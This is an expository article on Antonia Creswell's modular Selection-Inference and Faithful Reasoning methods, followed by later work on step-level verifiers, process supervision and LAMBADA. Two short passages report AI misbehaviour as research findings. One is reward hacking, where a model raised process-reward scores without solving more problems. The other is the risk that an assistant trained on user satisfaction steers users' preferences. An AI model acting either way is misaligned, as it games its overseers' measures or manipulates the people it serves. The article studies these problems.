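# Influence and critiques of Antonia Creswell's modular language-model reasoning work

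## How Selection-Inference and Faithful Reasoning work

Antonia Creswell, a machine-learning researcher, led two papers at the London laboratory DeepMind on making large language models (programs that learn to predict text) reason in explicit steps that a person can check. Murray Shanahan co-wrote both, and Irina Higgins co-wrote the first. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2023) describes a method, SI for short, that splits each step of reasoning between two calls to a model. One call chooses facts, and the other draws a conclusion from them. The paper came out in May 2022 and appeared at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. By then, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) had extended SI into a fuller system that can stop by itself and can return "Unknown" instead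 of an answer.

### Single inferences and chains of them

Creswell and her colleagues began by testing language models of up to 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 46 logic-related tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt and no further training. In the May 2022 version, *Selection-Inference* (2022), there are 50 tasks, and the models are from DeepMind's Gopher family. The models did fairly well on single inferences, such as whether one sentence follows from another, but did worse as questions needed more steps. Across 38 multiple-choice logic tasks, the largest model averaged only 13.6% above chance.

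Irrelevant text also hurt performance. On 2WikiMultiHop, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, the models averaged about 14% with the question alone and 1.5% when the prompt also included whole Wikipedia paragraphs. With only the relevant facts added, they averaged 36%. This is nearly the whole case for SI, because if a model does far better with the right facts than with pages of text, finding those facts deserves its own step.

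The usual remedy in 2022 was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning in one pass before answering and is able to see the question throughout. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a few worked examples with their reasoning written out were enough to elicit it. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answered directly gave 27. When the prompt included an example with its reasoning, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

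Creswell and colleagues objected that the reasoning in a chain of thought is often wrong even when the final answer is right, and they cited Wei's paper as evidence. The paper supports them less than they suggest, at least for mathematics, because Wei and colleagues found faulty reasoning in only two of the 50 solutions with correct answers that they read. The rate was higher on commonsense questions, where Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), judged the reasoning incorrect in 22% of a sample of 50 correct answers. How often the problem occurs therefore depends heavily on the task.

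### The Selection-Inference loop

SI starts from a context, a list of statements that contains everything needed to answer the question and usually some distractors. Write C_t for the context at step t and q for the question. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The selection module receives C_t and q, and returns a few statements from the context, s_t.
2. The inference module receives s_t and nothing else about the problem, and writes one new fact, f_t.
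3. The program adds the new fact to the context, so that C_{t+1} = C_t ∪ {f_t}, and the next step begins.

Both modules use the same off-the-shelf language model with different prompts. The experimenters fix the number of steps in advance, and the last inference is the answer.

At first Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selections freely, but it often made up facts. They instead used the model to score every statement already in the context. For each statement, the program adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its words, given the worked examples, the context, the question and anything selected so far. It selects the statement with the highest total, then repeats the scoring to choose the next one. This prevents the selection module from inventing facts, though it can still pick the wrong ones.

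A chain of thought has no such restriction. In one of their test problems, Greg is a white frog, Brian is a green rhino, and the task is to infer the colour of Julius, who is a frog. The model using a chain of thought wrote that Brian was a frog and concluded that Julius was green.

The inference module receives its facts in a fixed template ("... We know that ... Therefore,") and completes the sentence. Its prompt does not include the question, so it cannot jump to an answer the question suggests.

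The paper's main worked example is also about animals and their colours. The context includes the facts that Brian is a lion, Brian is white and Greg is a lion, and the question is what colour Greg is. In the first step, the selection module picks the two facts about Brian, and the inference module, whose prompt doesn't mention Greg, concludes that lions are white. This conclusion is added to the context. In the second step, the selection module pairs it with "Greg is a lion", and the inference module concludes that Greg is white. Readers can see from these steps that the answer is based on only one lion.

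Another run on a puzzle of the same type went less neatly. The first step produced an irrelevant remark about the colour of swans, and the second, which was the last allowed, produced "lions are often white". Answers in this task are one word long, so Creswell and colleagues take the last word of the last inference as the answer. The run therefore counts as correct, although its reasoning never mentions Greg. They present it as a case of recovery from an error, which it is, but the model got the answer through the scoring rule, without making the final deduction about Greg.

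### The ten-task test

Creswell and colleagues tested SI on five tasks from each of two datasets. A program generated the text in both, so every question has a known answer.

bAbI is the older of the two. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, built its 20 toy tasks from a simulation that works like a text adventure game: characters walk between rooms and pick things up, and the program turns their actions into short sentences. The vocabulary is about 150 words. SI faced tasks 1 to 3, which require one, two and three supporting facts ("Where is the football?"), task 15, on deduction, and task 16, on induction, which is where Greg comes from.

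*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) looks more like a logic exercise, with collections of facts and rules in templated English. In one example, Charlie is blue and big, anyone blue is kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. Proving that Charlie is quiet takes three rules applied in turn, so the question has depth 3. At depth 0 the context already contains the answer, and the deepest questions take five steps. The dataset has a closed-world version, where anything without a proof counts as false, and an open-world version, where it counts as unknown. Creswell and colleagues used the open-world version and dropped the unknowns, leaving statements that the context either proves or disproves.

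The table gives average accuracy over the ten tasks when the model has to produce the answer itself.

| Model size | Unaided | Chain of thought | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.94% | 41.32% | 58.75% |
| 280 billion parameters | 33.84% | 44.03% | – |

A small model with SI thus beat a model 40 times its size that used a chain of thought. The comparison with chain of thought is more informative than the one with the unaided model, because the chain-of-thought prompts contained the same worked examples with the same reasoning, only without the split into two modules. The unaided model's 2.94% is a poor baseline because it counts only exact matches with the expected wording. When the same model only had to score the possible answers, an easier test in which guessing earns some credit, it reached 59.21%. Creswell and colleagues report that SI still did significantly better than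 that, although the average they print for SI is slightly lower.

Two features of the set-up also favoured SI on ProofWriter. It ran for exactly as many steps as the problem required (one step at depth 0), so it didn't have to decide when to stop. And the program labelled a statement true if SI derived it and false otherwise. About half the statements are false, so a run that derived nothing useful would still be right about half the time. SI scored 57.93% on ProofWriter, against 15.73% for the same model with a chain of thought and 21.12% for the large one. Both baseline scores are well below random guessing, which suggests that the form of the answers accounts for part of the gap. SI's lead over the baselines also shrank as the proofs got deeper.

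The reasoning itself gives better evidence for the method. Two of the authors read the traces (the written sequences of steps) for 50 problems from each of the five bAbI tasks. They judged 60% of SI's selections valid, against 47% for chain of thought, and 56% of its inferences correct, against 38%. SI can select facts only from the context, so its facts always came from there. Chain of thought kept to facts from the context on 82% of task 1 problems and 6% of task 3 problems. Yet SI made a valid selection on only 12% of task 3 problems, which require three facts. Preventing a module from inventing facts does not help it find the right ones, and Creswell and colleagues name selection as the main point of failure.

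### What Faithful Reasoning added

Creswell and Shanahan kept the loop and replaced prompting with fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Each module is a 7-billion-parameter model from Chinchilla, a later DeepMind family, trained separately on single steps of correct reasoning. The selection module now writes the statements' labels instead of scoring the statements, as in "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1", and the program replaces the labels with the corresponding sentences, which also keeps invented facts out. Creswell and colleagues tried the same idea in the SI paper, where fine-tuning raised accuracy on ProofWriter from 57.93% to 78.95%.

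The main new part is the halter, which decides when to stop. After every inference, it is prompted with the question and the latest inference, and judges whether the answer is now known. If not, the system takes another step. If so, the halter gets a second prompt with the inference and the answer choices but not the question, and picks the choice that matches the inference most closely. For example, if the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and the latest inference is that congestion usually falls as runways increase, the halter only has to match that inference to "increasing the number of runways at the airport". If the system reaches its step limit before the halter judges the answer known, it returns "Unknown". For ProofWriter, a single prompt covers both stages, because the question contains no clues to its answer. The system also uses a value function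 to score partial traces and guide a search among them.

Besides ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan wanted problems in ordinary English, so they made a dataset called EntailmentBankQA. They based it on EntailmentBank, which Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021). For EntailmentBank, trained annotators wrote out how the answers to 1,840 grade-school science questions follow from simple facts, in about three steps on average. A system working on EntailmentBank is given the answer and must justify it, while one working on EntailmentBankQA is given the context, the question and the choices, and must find both the answer and the reasoning. Task 1 supplies only the facts needed, and Task 2 adds distractors, of which there are 15 to 20 in the original dataset.

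Even with the annotators' own reasoning as input, the halter chose the right answer on only 88.8% of the science questions in EntailmentBankQA, though it was almost always right on ProofWriter. The "Unknown" option was useful, since the system was right on 87.5% of the questions it did answer in Task 1 and 83.7% in Task 2.

### Connected, valid and faithful traces

Creswell and Shanahan also said precisely what they wanted from a trace. A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of selected statements and i is the inference from them. A trace consists of a context C and a sequence of such steps. Two definitions build on this:

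- A trace is **connected** if every statement in every selection s_k either belongs to C or is an earlier inference i_j, with j < k.
- A trace is **valid** if it is connected and every inference i_k follows logically from its selection s_k.

The use of labels almost guarantees connection. On EntailmentBankQA, the system used made-up facts in at most 1% of problems, which Creswell and Shanahan attribute to malformed output. Labels do not guarantee validity, because the inference module may write nonsense if the selection module picks two unrelated statements. Creswell and Shanahan concede they cannot rule this out.

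In one sample of SI's output on EntailmentBank, the question was how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. From the facts that the Sun is a star and that a planet takes one planetary year to orbit its star, the inference module concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth in a solar year. The next step reversed this, and the trace ended with the correct answer of one year. The trace is connected, because every selected fact came from the context or the previous step, but it is not valid. Creswell and colleagues had found the same fault, a correct conclusion reached through invalid reasoning, in chains of thought. Greg's trace also fails by the strict definition, since one lion being white does not entail that lions are white.

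"Faithful" in the title of the 2022 paper refers to this logical standard. Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful when its "underlying computations mirror standard definitions of logical validity". Tafjord and colleagues had earlier used the word differently, calling a proof faithful if it reflects the model's internal decisions rather than an after-the-fact rationalisation. That property is explanatory faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

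A trace can have either validity or explanatory faithfulness without the other. A model might guess an answer and then write a valid proof of it that explains nothing about the guess. The trace about the Sun is invalid, yet it may accurately record how the system got to "a year". The modular design gives some reason to expect explanatory faithfulness, because the answer has to pass through an inference step that does not receive the question. But the selection module does receive the question, and a trace records which facts it ranked highest without recording why. If the model already leaned towards "white", it could favour the facts that lead there, and the trace would look the same.

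## Search over reasoning steps and process supervision

SI commits to one selection at each step, so a poor early choice can spoil the steps that depend on it. Creswell and her co-authors noted in *Selection-Inference* that choosing the first facts of a long proof takes planning, and they listed search over alternative traces as future work. Faithful Reasoning includes such a search. It samples from the selection module several times to get different selections, then uses a value function to decide which of the resulting traces to continue.

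### The value function

The value function is another fine-tuned language model. Its input is the context, the question and the trace so far, followed by the words "The above reasoning steps are". The trace's score is the log-probability the model assigns to "correct" as the next word. Creswell and Shanahan count a step as correct only if it is logically valid and lies on the shortest known proof. Valid steps that don't advance the proof count as incorrect, so the score reflects progress as well as validity.

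Both datasets come with proofs, which supplied the correct examples. To make an incorrect one, Creswell and Shanahan took a correct step, replaced one of its supporting facts with a random statement from the context, and let the inference module draw a conclusion. Nobody had to write or label bad reasoning, and each proof could yield many bad traces. But every incorrect example begins with a wrong selection, so the value function never trains on the right facts followed by a bad conclusion. This hardly matters on ProofWriter, because the inference module is almost never wrong when it gets the right facts. On the science questions of EntailmentBankQA, only 64% of its conclusions were close enough to the annotators' own to pass an automatic comparison, so a scorer that could spot bad inferences would have been more useful there.

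The value function also learned the "shortest proof" criterion only loosely. Its top-scoring ProofWriter trace derives the same fact, that the rabbit needs the rabbit, three times in a row. Creswell and Shanahan explain that proofs in the dataset often repeat steps too. The second-highest-scoring trace includes a deduction about a bald eagle that is unnecessary for the reference proof.

### Beam search and what it contributed

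The search keeps a fixed number of traces, B, and tries P ways of continuing each:

1. Starting from an empty trace, SI produces P candidate first steps.
2. The value function scores them, and the program keeps the best B.
3. SI produces P candidate next steps for each surviving trace, which makes B × P traces, and the program again keeps the best B.
4. This repeats until every surviving trace has halted.

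For example, with B = 2 and P = 3, the search keeps two of six candidate traces in every round after the first. It takes many more model calls than generating a single trace.

Creswell and Shanahan measured what search contributed by running SI with and without it. They made the same comparison using a model of equal size that they had trained to write the whole proof without separate modules. All four systems in the table use the halter to produce the answer.

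| System | ProofWriter, overall | ProofWriter, depth 5 | EntailmentBankQA Task 1 | EntailmentBankQA Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass proof model | 79.9% | 44.6% | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| One-pass proof model with search | 85.4% | 56.8% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| SI | 78.3% | 38.4% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| SI with search | 88.1% | 63.4% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

Without search, SI trails the one-pass model in every column. Search therefore accounted for much of the system's accuracy, and the split into selection and inference did not raise it on its own. SI gained more from search than the one-pass model, especially on the deepest problems, where SI's accuracy rose by 25 points. The modules may give search better candidates. But on Task 2, which has distractors, the one-pass model with search still scored higher, although its proofs more often contained invented facts.

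The halter also accounts for part of the result. A model that wrote a proof and then its own answer reached only 65.4% on ProofWriter, well below the model that wrote its proof in one pass, without search, but had a halter.

The value function also seems fairly general. When Creswell and Shanahan trained it on the science questions and used it on ProofWriter, SI scored 88.0%, almost the same as with a value function trained on ProofWriter.

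### Earlier verifiers and later searches

Creswell and Shanahan's contribution was to combine learned verifiers with step-level search, both of which already existed, and to make the training data with little effort. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues had trained verifiers to judge solutions to mathematical word problems, and in early 2022 Kaj Bostrom and colleagues had searched step by step for a proof that a set of statements entails a hypothesis. Creswell and Shanahan discuss both, and contrast their value function, which scores unfinished traces, with verifiers that score whole ones. Bostrom's search tries every possible pair of statements, whereas theirs samples selections of any size and uses the learned score to discard most of them. Allowing any size matters on ProofWriter, where a rule may have several conditions.

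Later systems resemble Faithful Reasoning. *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2023) describes separate models for selection, deduction and verification. Before committing to a selection, the system simulates several further steps of selection and deduction, then adjusts the selection's score based on the results. This addresses the planning problem that SI had left open. In *Deductive Beam Search* (2024), a language model proposes n next steps for each of m partial solutions, and a trained verifier checks whether each step follows from its premises. A solution's score is the product of its steps' scores. The verifier targets bad inferences, which the value function's training examples never isolated. The resemblance alone does not show that these systems derive from Faithful Reasoning, since Bostrom's search came before all three.

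### Process and outcome supervision at DeepMind

Creswell and Shanahan used the value function only to choose among reasoning traces, not to train the modules that generated them. Three months later, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied how using judgments of reasoning in training affects models, comparing process supervision, which evaluates each step, with outcome supervision, which evaluates only the final answer. Creswell and Higgins are among its nine authors, and Creswell and Shanahan thank two others, Jonathan Uesato and Ramana Kumar, for discussions in the acknowledgements of the Faithful Reasoning paper.

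Uesato and colleagues' paper is connected to Creswell's work more through shared authors than through citations. It cites SI three times: for the observation that models can reach right answers through wrong reasoning, as an example of training on correct steps, and as a "strictly modular" exception to its warning that written reasoning may not match a model's internal reasoning. It does not cite Faithful Reasoning, so it does not acknowledge any influence from that paper's value function.

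They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with human-written solutions, and a base model with 70 billion parameters. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate the human solutions. For outcome supervision, they prompted it with a handful of examples to write its own solutions, trained it on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle.

They also trained two kinds of reward model. An outcome-supervised model learns to predict, after each step, whether the final answer will be right. A process reward model learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The process reward model is similar in form to the value function, since both evaluate an unfinished solution after each step. But its examples of wrong steps were real model mistakes,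 whereas the value function learned from random substitutions.

At test time the model generated 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. In the next table, reasoning error is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
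| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on the outcome-supervised reward model | Outcome-supervised reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Outcome supervision nearly matched process supervision on final answers with far less human input, but its reasoning was worse. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the model must find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied to get 12. Because the final answer is right, outcome supervision does not penalize the false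 statement.

The last row beat the best earlier results, which were 16.8% for final-answer error and 14.0% for reasoning error. Process supervision can't take all the credit, because that model combined imitation of human solutions with a reward model trained only on final answers. The small differences near the bottom of the table also mean little, because annotators checked 200 solutions per model and the 3.4% could be anywhere from 0% to 6.8%, depending on whether both raters or just one must flag a mistake for it to count.

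A reward model trained on final answers performed well partly because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

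Step-level search worked less well for them. In early experiments, choosing the best candidate after every step raised final-answer error by one or two points compared with choosing among complete solutions. This may be because a complete solution shows where each step led. They still used step-by-step selection to generate training data, sampling 96 candidates for each step and keeping the one the process reward model scored highest, which is equivalent to a beam search with B = 1. The resulting model had 12.9% final-answer error and 3.8% reasoning error, no better than the last row of the table.

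The team also had a safety reason for caring about process. An assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction has an incentive to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, an action gets no extra reward for changing their future preferences. GSM8K cannot test this argument because it involves no users whose preferences could be changed.

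### Let's Verify Step by Step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with much more data in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-4 to score solutions to MATH, a set of problems much harder than GSM8K. Cobbe, who had led the 2021 work on verifiers, was a primary author. Annotators labelled each step positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative one. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many labels as the DeepMind team had.

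The neutral label covers steps that are correct but make no progress. Faithful Reasoning would have labeled such steps incorrect.

Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, because the model was certainly mistaken about at least one step in each. In smaller experiments, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

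In the main test by Lightman and colleagues, a separate model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each method picked one per problem. The process reward model scored each solution by multiplying its step scores to get the probability that every step was correct. Its pick was right on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The ranking was the same on questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome-supervised one 63.8%.

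The two reward models had different training sets, so the main result is not a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of human annotators to label them. Process supervision again performed better at every amount of data they tried. They believe this also resolves the apparent conflict with the DeepMind result, because a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision and did better only with more step labels. The explanation is plausible, though the two studies also used different models and problems.

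The reward model ranked complete solutions and was not used to search over steps. Only the general idea of scoring each step carried over from 2022, and its clear predecessor is the DeepMind comparison, which Lightman and colleagues describe as closely related and whose method they largely follow. They cite SI, along with a paper by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, for the claim that models trained with outcome supervision regularly reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. They do not cite SI for its modular design, and they do not cite Faithful Reasoning at all.

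*Selection-Inference* is a weak source for that claim. Creswell and her co-authors tested chains of thought from prompted models, without outcome supervision. Apart from Wei's paper, their main text relies mostly on examples from Zelikman's. Their own ratings of bAbI traces, in the published version, do not separate problems with right answers from those with wrong ones, and only one of the five chains of thought they print ends in a right answer. In that example, Bernhard and Lily are frogs, Lily is green, and Brian is a green lion. The model wrote that Brian was a frog and concluded that Bernhard was green. This illustrates a right answer from a false premise, but Zelikman's method, which trains a model on its own solutions whenever the answer is right, is much closer to what the claim describes. The best evidence is in the DeepMind table, where training on final answers alone left wrong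 steps in about a fifth of the solutions with correct answers.

### Step-level verifiers in 2026

Process reward models are still in use, but reinforcement learning on final answers has become the main way to train reasoning models in mathematics. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of solutions to one problem, has a program check their answers, and reinforces the solutions that did better than the group's average. When every solution in the group fails, there is no difference to learn from. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that this happened on more than 40% of MATH problems for two small models before training.

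Step scores could fill the gap, but training on them directly risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its scores without solving more problems. Agrawal and colleagues observed this when they combined the step scores into a single reward. The scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. On harder problems, the process reward model also gave low scores to many correct solutions. Faithful Reasoning had less risk of reward hacking because it used its value function only to rank traces, which does not train the model to exploit the function's mistakes.

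Their remedy is to use the answer checker whenever its results distinguish between solutions, and to use step scores only when every sampled solution fails. Each step then gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps, measured against the group average, so a stylistic trick that raises every score by the same amount gives no advantage. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion.

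The other difficulty is obtaining step labels. Human labels are expensive, and the usual automatic method labels a step good if some continuation from it reaches the right answer, which can also happen after a bad step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without step labels. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, judges each step, and then judges the whole solution. Training rewards only the final judgment. If checking the steps helps the model judge the whole solution, training should also make it better at checking steps.

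They back this up with a lower bound. Let D be whether the solution is right, Y the true step labels, Z the model's written reasoning, and R its internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much information the written reasoning adds about the steps, beyond what R already contains. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning. The second is the binary entropy of the model's error rate P_e, which is small when its final verdicts are accurate. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when all the step labels are known. So if a solution is hard to judge without reasoning, the model judges it accurately, and the steps largely determine the outcome, then the reasoning must contain information about the steps. This generalizes the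 DeepMind team's 2022 finding that a reward model trained on final answers also tracked the steps.

The method works well on mathematics. On ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. Fan and colleagues used 3,200 training solutions to raise a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5, which is lower than the smaller but newer model's score before training. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that was only prompted to check the steps, had the top score in the comparison, 87.9.

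The gains were smaller on tasks where a model uses tools over several turns. On these tasks, the same 4-billion-parameter model found 49.1% of first errors, up from 43.7%. Smaller gains are what the bound would suggest, since an agent can make a bad move and still finish the task, which makes the outcome weaker evidence about the steps.

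## The LAMBADA comparison: accuracy, cost and narrow benchmarks

Search made Faithful Reasoning more accurate but multiplied its model calls. Both DeepMind papers tested their systems on short, tidy problems. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues at Google Research, December 2022) proposed a design that needs fewer model calls. It argued that SI reasons in the wrong direction and used it as a baseline for a system that reasons in the opposite direction.

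### Forward and backward chaining

SI uses forward chaining. It starts from the given facts and adds conclusions until one answers the question. LAMBADA uses backward chaining. It starts from a goal (the statement to prove or disprove), finds a rule that could settle it, and turns the rule's conditions into new goals.

Suppose the ProofWriter example about Charlie, who is blue and big, also includes the rule that big people are strong. The goal is "Charlie is quiet".

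- **Forward:** Charlie is blue, so he is kind. He is kind, so he is young. He is big and young, so he is quiet.
- **Backward:** Only one rule ends in "quiet", and it requires Charlie to be big and young. That he is big is a given fact. To be young he must be kind, and to be kind he must be blue, which is also a given fact.

Both directions use the same three rules. But forward chaining can go wrong at the first step by concluding that Charlie is strong, which is true but doesn't help the proof. The word "quiet" gives SI's selection module no indication that being blue matters. Backward chaining never considers the rule about strength, because none of its goals involve strength.

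LAMBADA has four modules, each the same language model with a different prompt. One checks whether a given fact settles the goal, another finds rules whose conclusions match the goal, a third turns a rule's conditions into sub-goals, and the fourth checks whether the rule's conclusion agrees with the goal or contradicts it. An ordinary program connects them. It tries shorter rules first, backtracks when a sub-goal fails, and returns "Unknown" when it runs out of rules or reaches a depth limit.

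Kazemi and colleagues also object to how SI selects statements. Forward chaining often needs two facts and a rule together, but SI picks them one at a time and can't undo a bad first choice. In their example, the goal is to determine whether Anne is white from 12 statements, which make 220 possible sets of three. The objection is sound, but the example is easier than they suggest, because two other sets prove the goal besides the one they name.

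### Accuracy

Kazemi and colleagues ran every method on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They tested on ProofWriter, including the problems whose correct answer is "unknown", and on PrOntoQA, which Abulhair Saparov and He He generated to study how models plan proofs. PrOntoQA's sentences are even more uniform than ProofWriter's, but its problems usually offer several lines of reasoning, only one of which leads to the proof. They also used ParaRules, a version of ProofWriter that crowdworkers reworded into more natural English.

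| Dataset | LAMBADA's gain over chain of thought | LAMBADA's gain over SI |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter with unknowns, depth 5 | 44% | 56% |
| PrOntoQA, depth 5 | 37% | 113% |
| ParaRules | 43% | Not tested |

These gains are relative, so 113% means LAMBADA got slightly more than twice as many questions right as SI. Since LAMBADA can't have scored above 100%, SI scored at most 47% on PrOntoQA, below the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. SI's score is low partly because any statement it fails to prove counts as false, as in DeepMind's ProofWriter test. At depth 5, PrOntoQA has more true statements than false ones, so a failed run is more likely to give a wrong answer.

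The gains also imply that chain of thought beat SI on both datasets, which reverses DeepMind's result with a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models may need less help from modules. Kazemi and colleagues expected this, and suggest that stronger models could work with the problem divided into fewer, larger parts.

However, answer accuracy overstates how well chain of thought reasons. On ProofWriter without the unknowns, its accuracy hardly fell as proofs got deeper. Kazemi and colleagues read 50 of its correct answers at depth 5 and found that only 28% had correct proofs. In 48%, the model had invented facts or rules, often as a shortcut to the right answer. This supports Creswell's criticism of chain of thought much more strongly than the mathematics examples in Wei's paper do. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct. Kazemi and colleagues did not check SI's proofs in the same way, so SI may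 have reasoned better than chain of thought despite its lower scores.

Kazemi and colleagues also tried a chain of thought that runs backward from the goal. Its answers were about as accurate as those of ordinary chain of thought, but its proofs were much worse, and they concluded that backward chaining needs separate modules to work. LAMBADA therefore supports SI's modular approach but rejects its forward direction. The paper cites SI and uses it as a baseline, but Kazemi and colleagues credit classical automated reasoning for backward chaining and do not say that they took the modular approach from SI.

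### Fairness of the comparison

The comparison was fair to SI in some ways. SI ran on the same model as LAMBADA and used DeepMind's own worked examples for ProofWriter. It also used LAMBADA's fact-checking module to choose among true, false and unknown, and that module was nearly always right when tested alone.

Besides working in a different direction from SI, LAMBADA can abandon a failed rule and try another, while SI commits to every selection. The comparison is therefore partly between a system that searches and one that doesn't, and search had mattered a great deal in Faithful Reasoning. Faithful Reasoning came out four months before LAMBADA, but Kazemi and colleagues cite it only as an example of a system whose halter needs training on intermediate labels. They reasonably limited the comparison to methods that learn from examples in the prompt, so their results apply to the SI of May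 2022 and not to its successor.

SI is at a further disadvantage on questions that have no definite answer. *Selection-Inference* assumes that every question has one, and lists unanswerable questions as future work. The dataset that produced the 56% gain includes such questions.

Kazemi and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that forward chaining itself is to blame. The first is that SI repeats inferences. Among ProofWriter problems at depth 5 where a proof existed but SI answered "Unknown", only 29% of runs had no repeated inferences, and in 7% all five inferences were identical. Repetition is a serious fault when a proof needs all five steps, but a program could fix much of it by rejecting any inference already in the context. Kazemi and colleagues gave SI no such safeguard, although LAMBADA has a comparable one: its program stores earlier results and stops when a goal recurs.

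Their other evidence is that SI's later inferences were less likely to belong to the correct proof. They attribute this to the growing context, but SI adds only one statement per step, so by the fifth step it has added only four. Compounding errors seem a more likely cause, because a step that depends on an earlier conclusion can't succeed if SI never drew that conclusion. The sample includes only problems that SI failed, which makes this hard to settle.

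These differences in design matter more than who ran SI, although having a rival team run it may have affected the prompts. Kazemi and colleagues reworded the chain-of-thought examples for PrOntoQA after finding that PaLM did much better on deep problems when sentences began with words like "Since" and "So". They report no similar tuning for SI.

### Counting model calls

On ProofWriter, LAMBADA made 3.8 times fewer model calls than SI at depth 1 and 11.8 times fewer at depth 5. Kazemi and colleagues do not define a call, but they probably counted one for every statement SI scored, since its selection module scores the whole context before each choice. They describe SI as making one call for each statement it selects. Under that count, five steps with three statements each would take 15 selection calls and five inference calls. LAMBADA would then have averaged about two calls per problem,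 which is enough only if a given fact settles the question at once.

If so, much of the gap comes from the scoring method rather than forward chaining. Scoring calls can also run in parallel, whereas Kazemi and colleagues list as a limitation that each LAMBADA call depends on the one before. Faithful Reasoning had already removed the scoring calls by having the selection module output labels. Without search, it makes ten calls for five steps, plus the calls to the halter.

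Search adds many more model calls. For example, a five-step beam search with three continuations per trace (P = 3) and two traces kept (B = 2) produces three candidates at the first step and six at each of the other four, for a total of 3 + 4 × 6 = 27. Each candidate needs a selection call, an inference call and a value call, which makes 81 calls, compared with one for a chain of thought. For K steps the total is 3P(1 + (K − 1)B), not counting calls to the halter.

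The number of calls is a poor measure of computation when models differ in size. The computation for each word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so 81 calls to a 7-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one call of the same length to PaLM 540B. LAMBADA could not easily switch to a small model, because its fact-checking and rule-finding modules became much less accurate with a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, and some modules were close to guessing with 8 billion parameters. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that LAMBADA needs many more calls than chain of thought.

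### Templated sentences and supplied facts

LAMBADA criticised SI's method but mostly used the same kind of benchmark. In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct words in the test sets of several logic benchmarks. RuleTaker, the predecessor of ProofWriter, has 67, and a later version of PrOntoQA has 108. Two collections of exam questions, ReClor and LogiQA2, have 7,785 and 13,546. Chung, Liu and colleagues argue that results on benchmarks with such small vocabularies as RuleTaker's and PrOntoQA's may be biased. Wording can affect performance. On the four-choice problems in DivLogicEval, GPT-4 scored 39.1% when the logic was in symbols and 32.2% when it was in varied English.

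When Kazemi and colleagues replaced ProofWriter's names, adjectives, verbs and sentence templates with new ones, LAMBADA's accuracy barely changed, so a method tested on a small vocabulary doesn't necessarily depend on it. They didn't run SI on the altered problems, and they left it out of the ParaRules test because of its low scores and the many model calls it needed.

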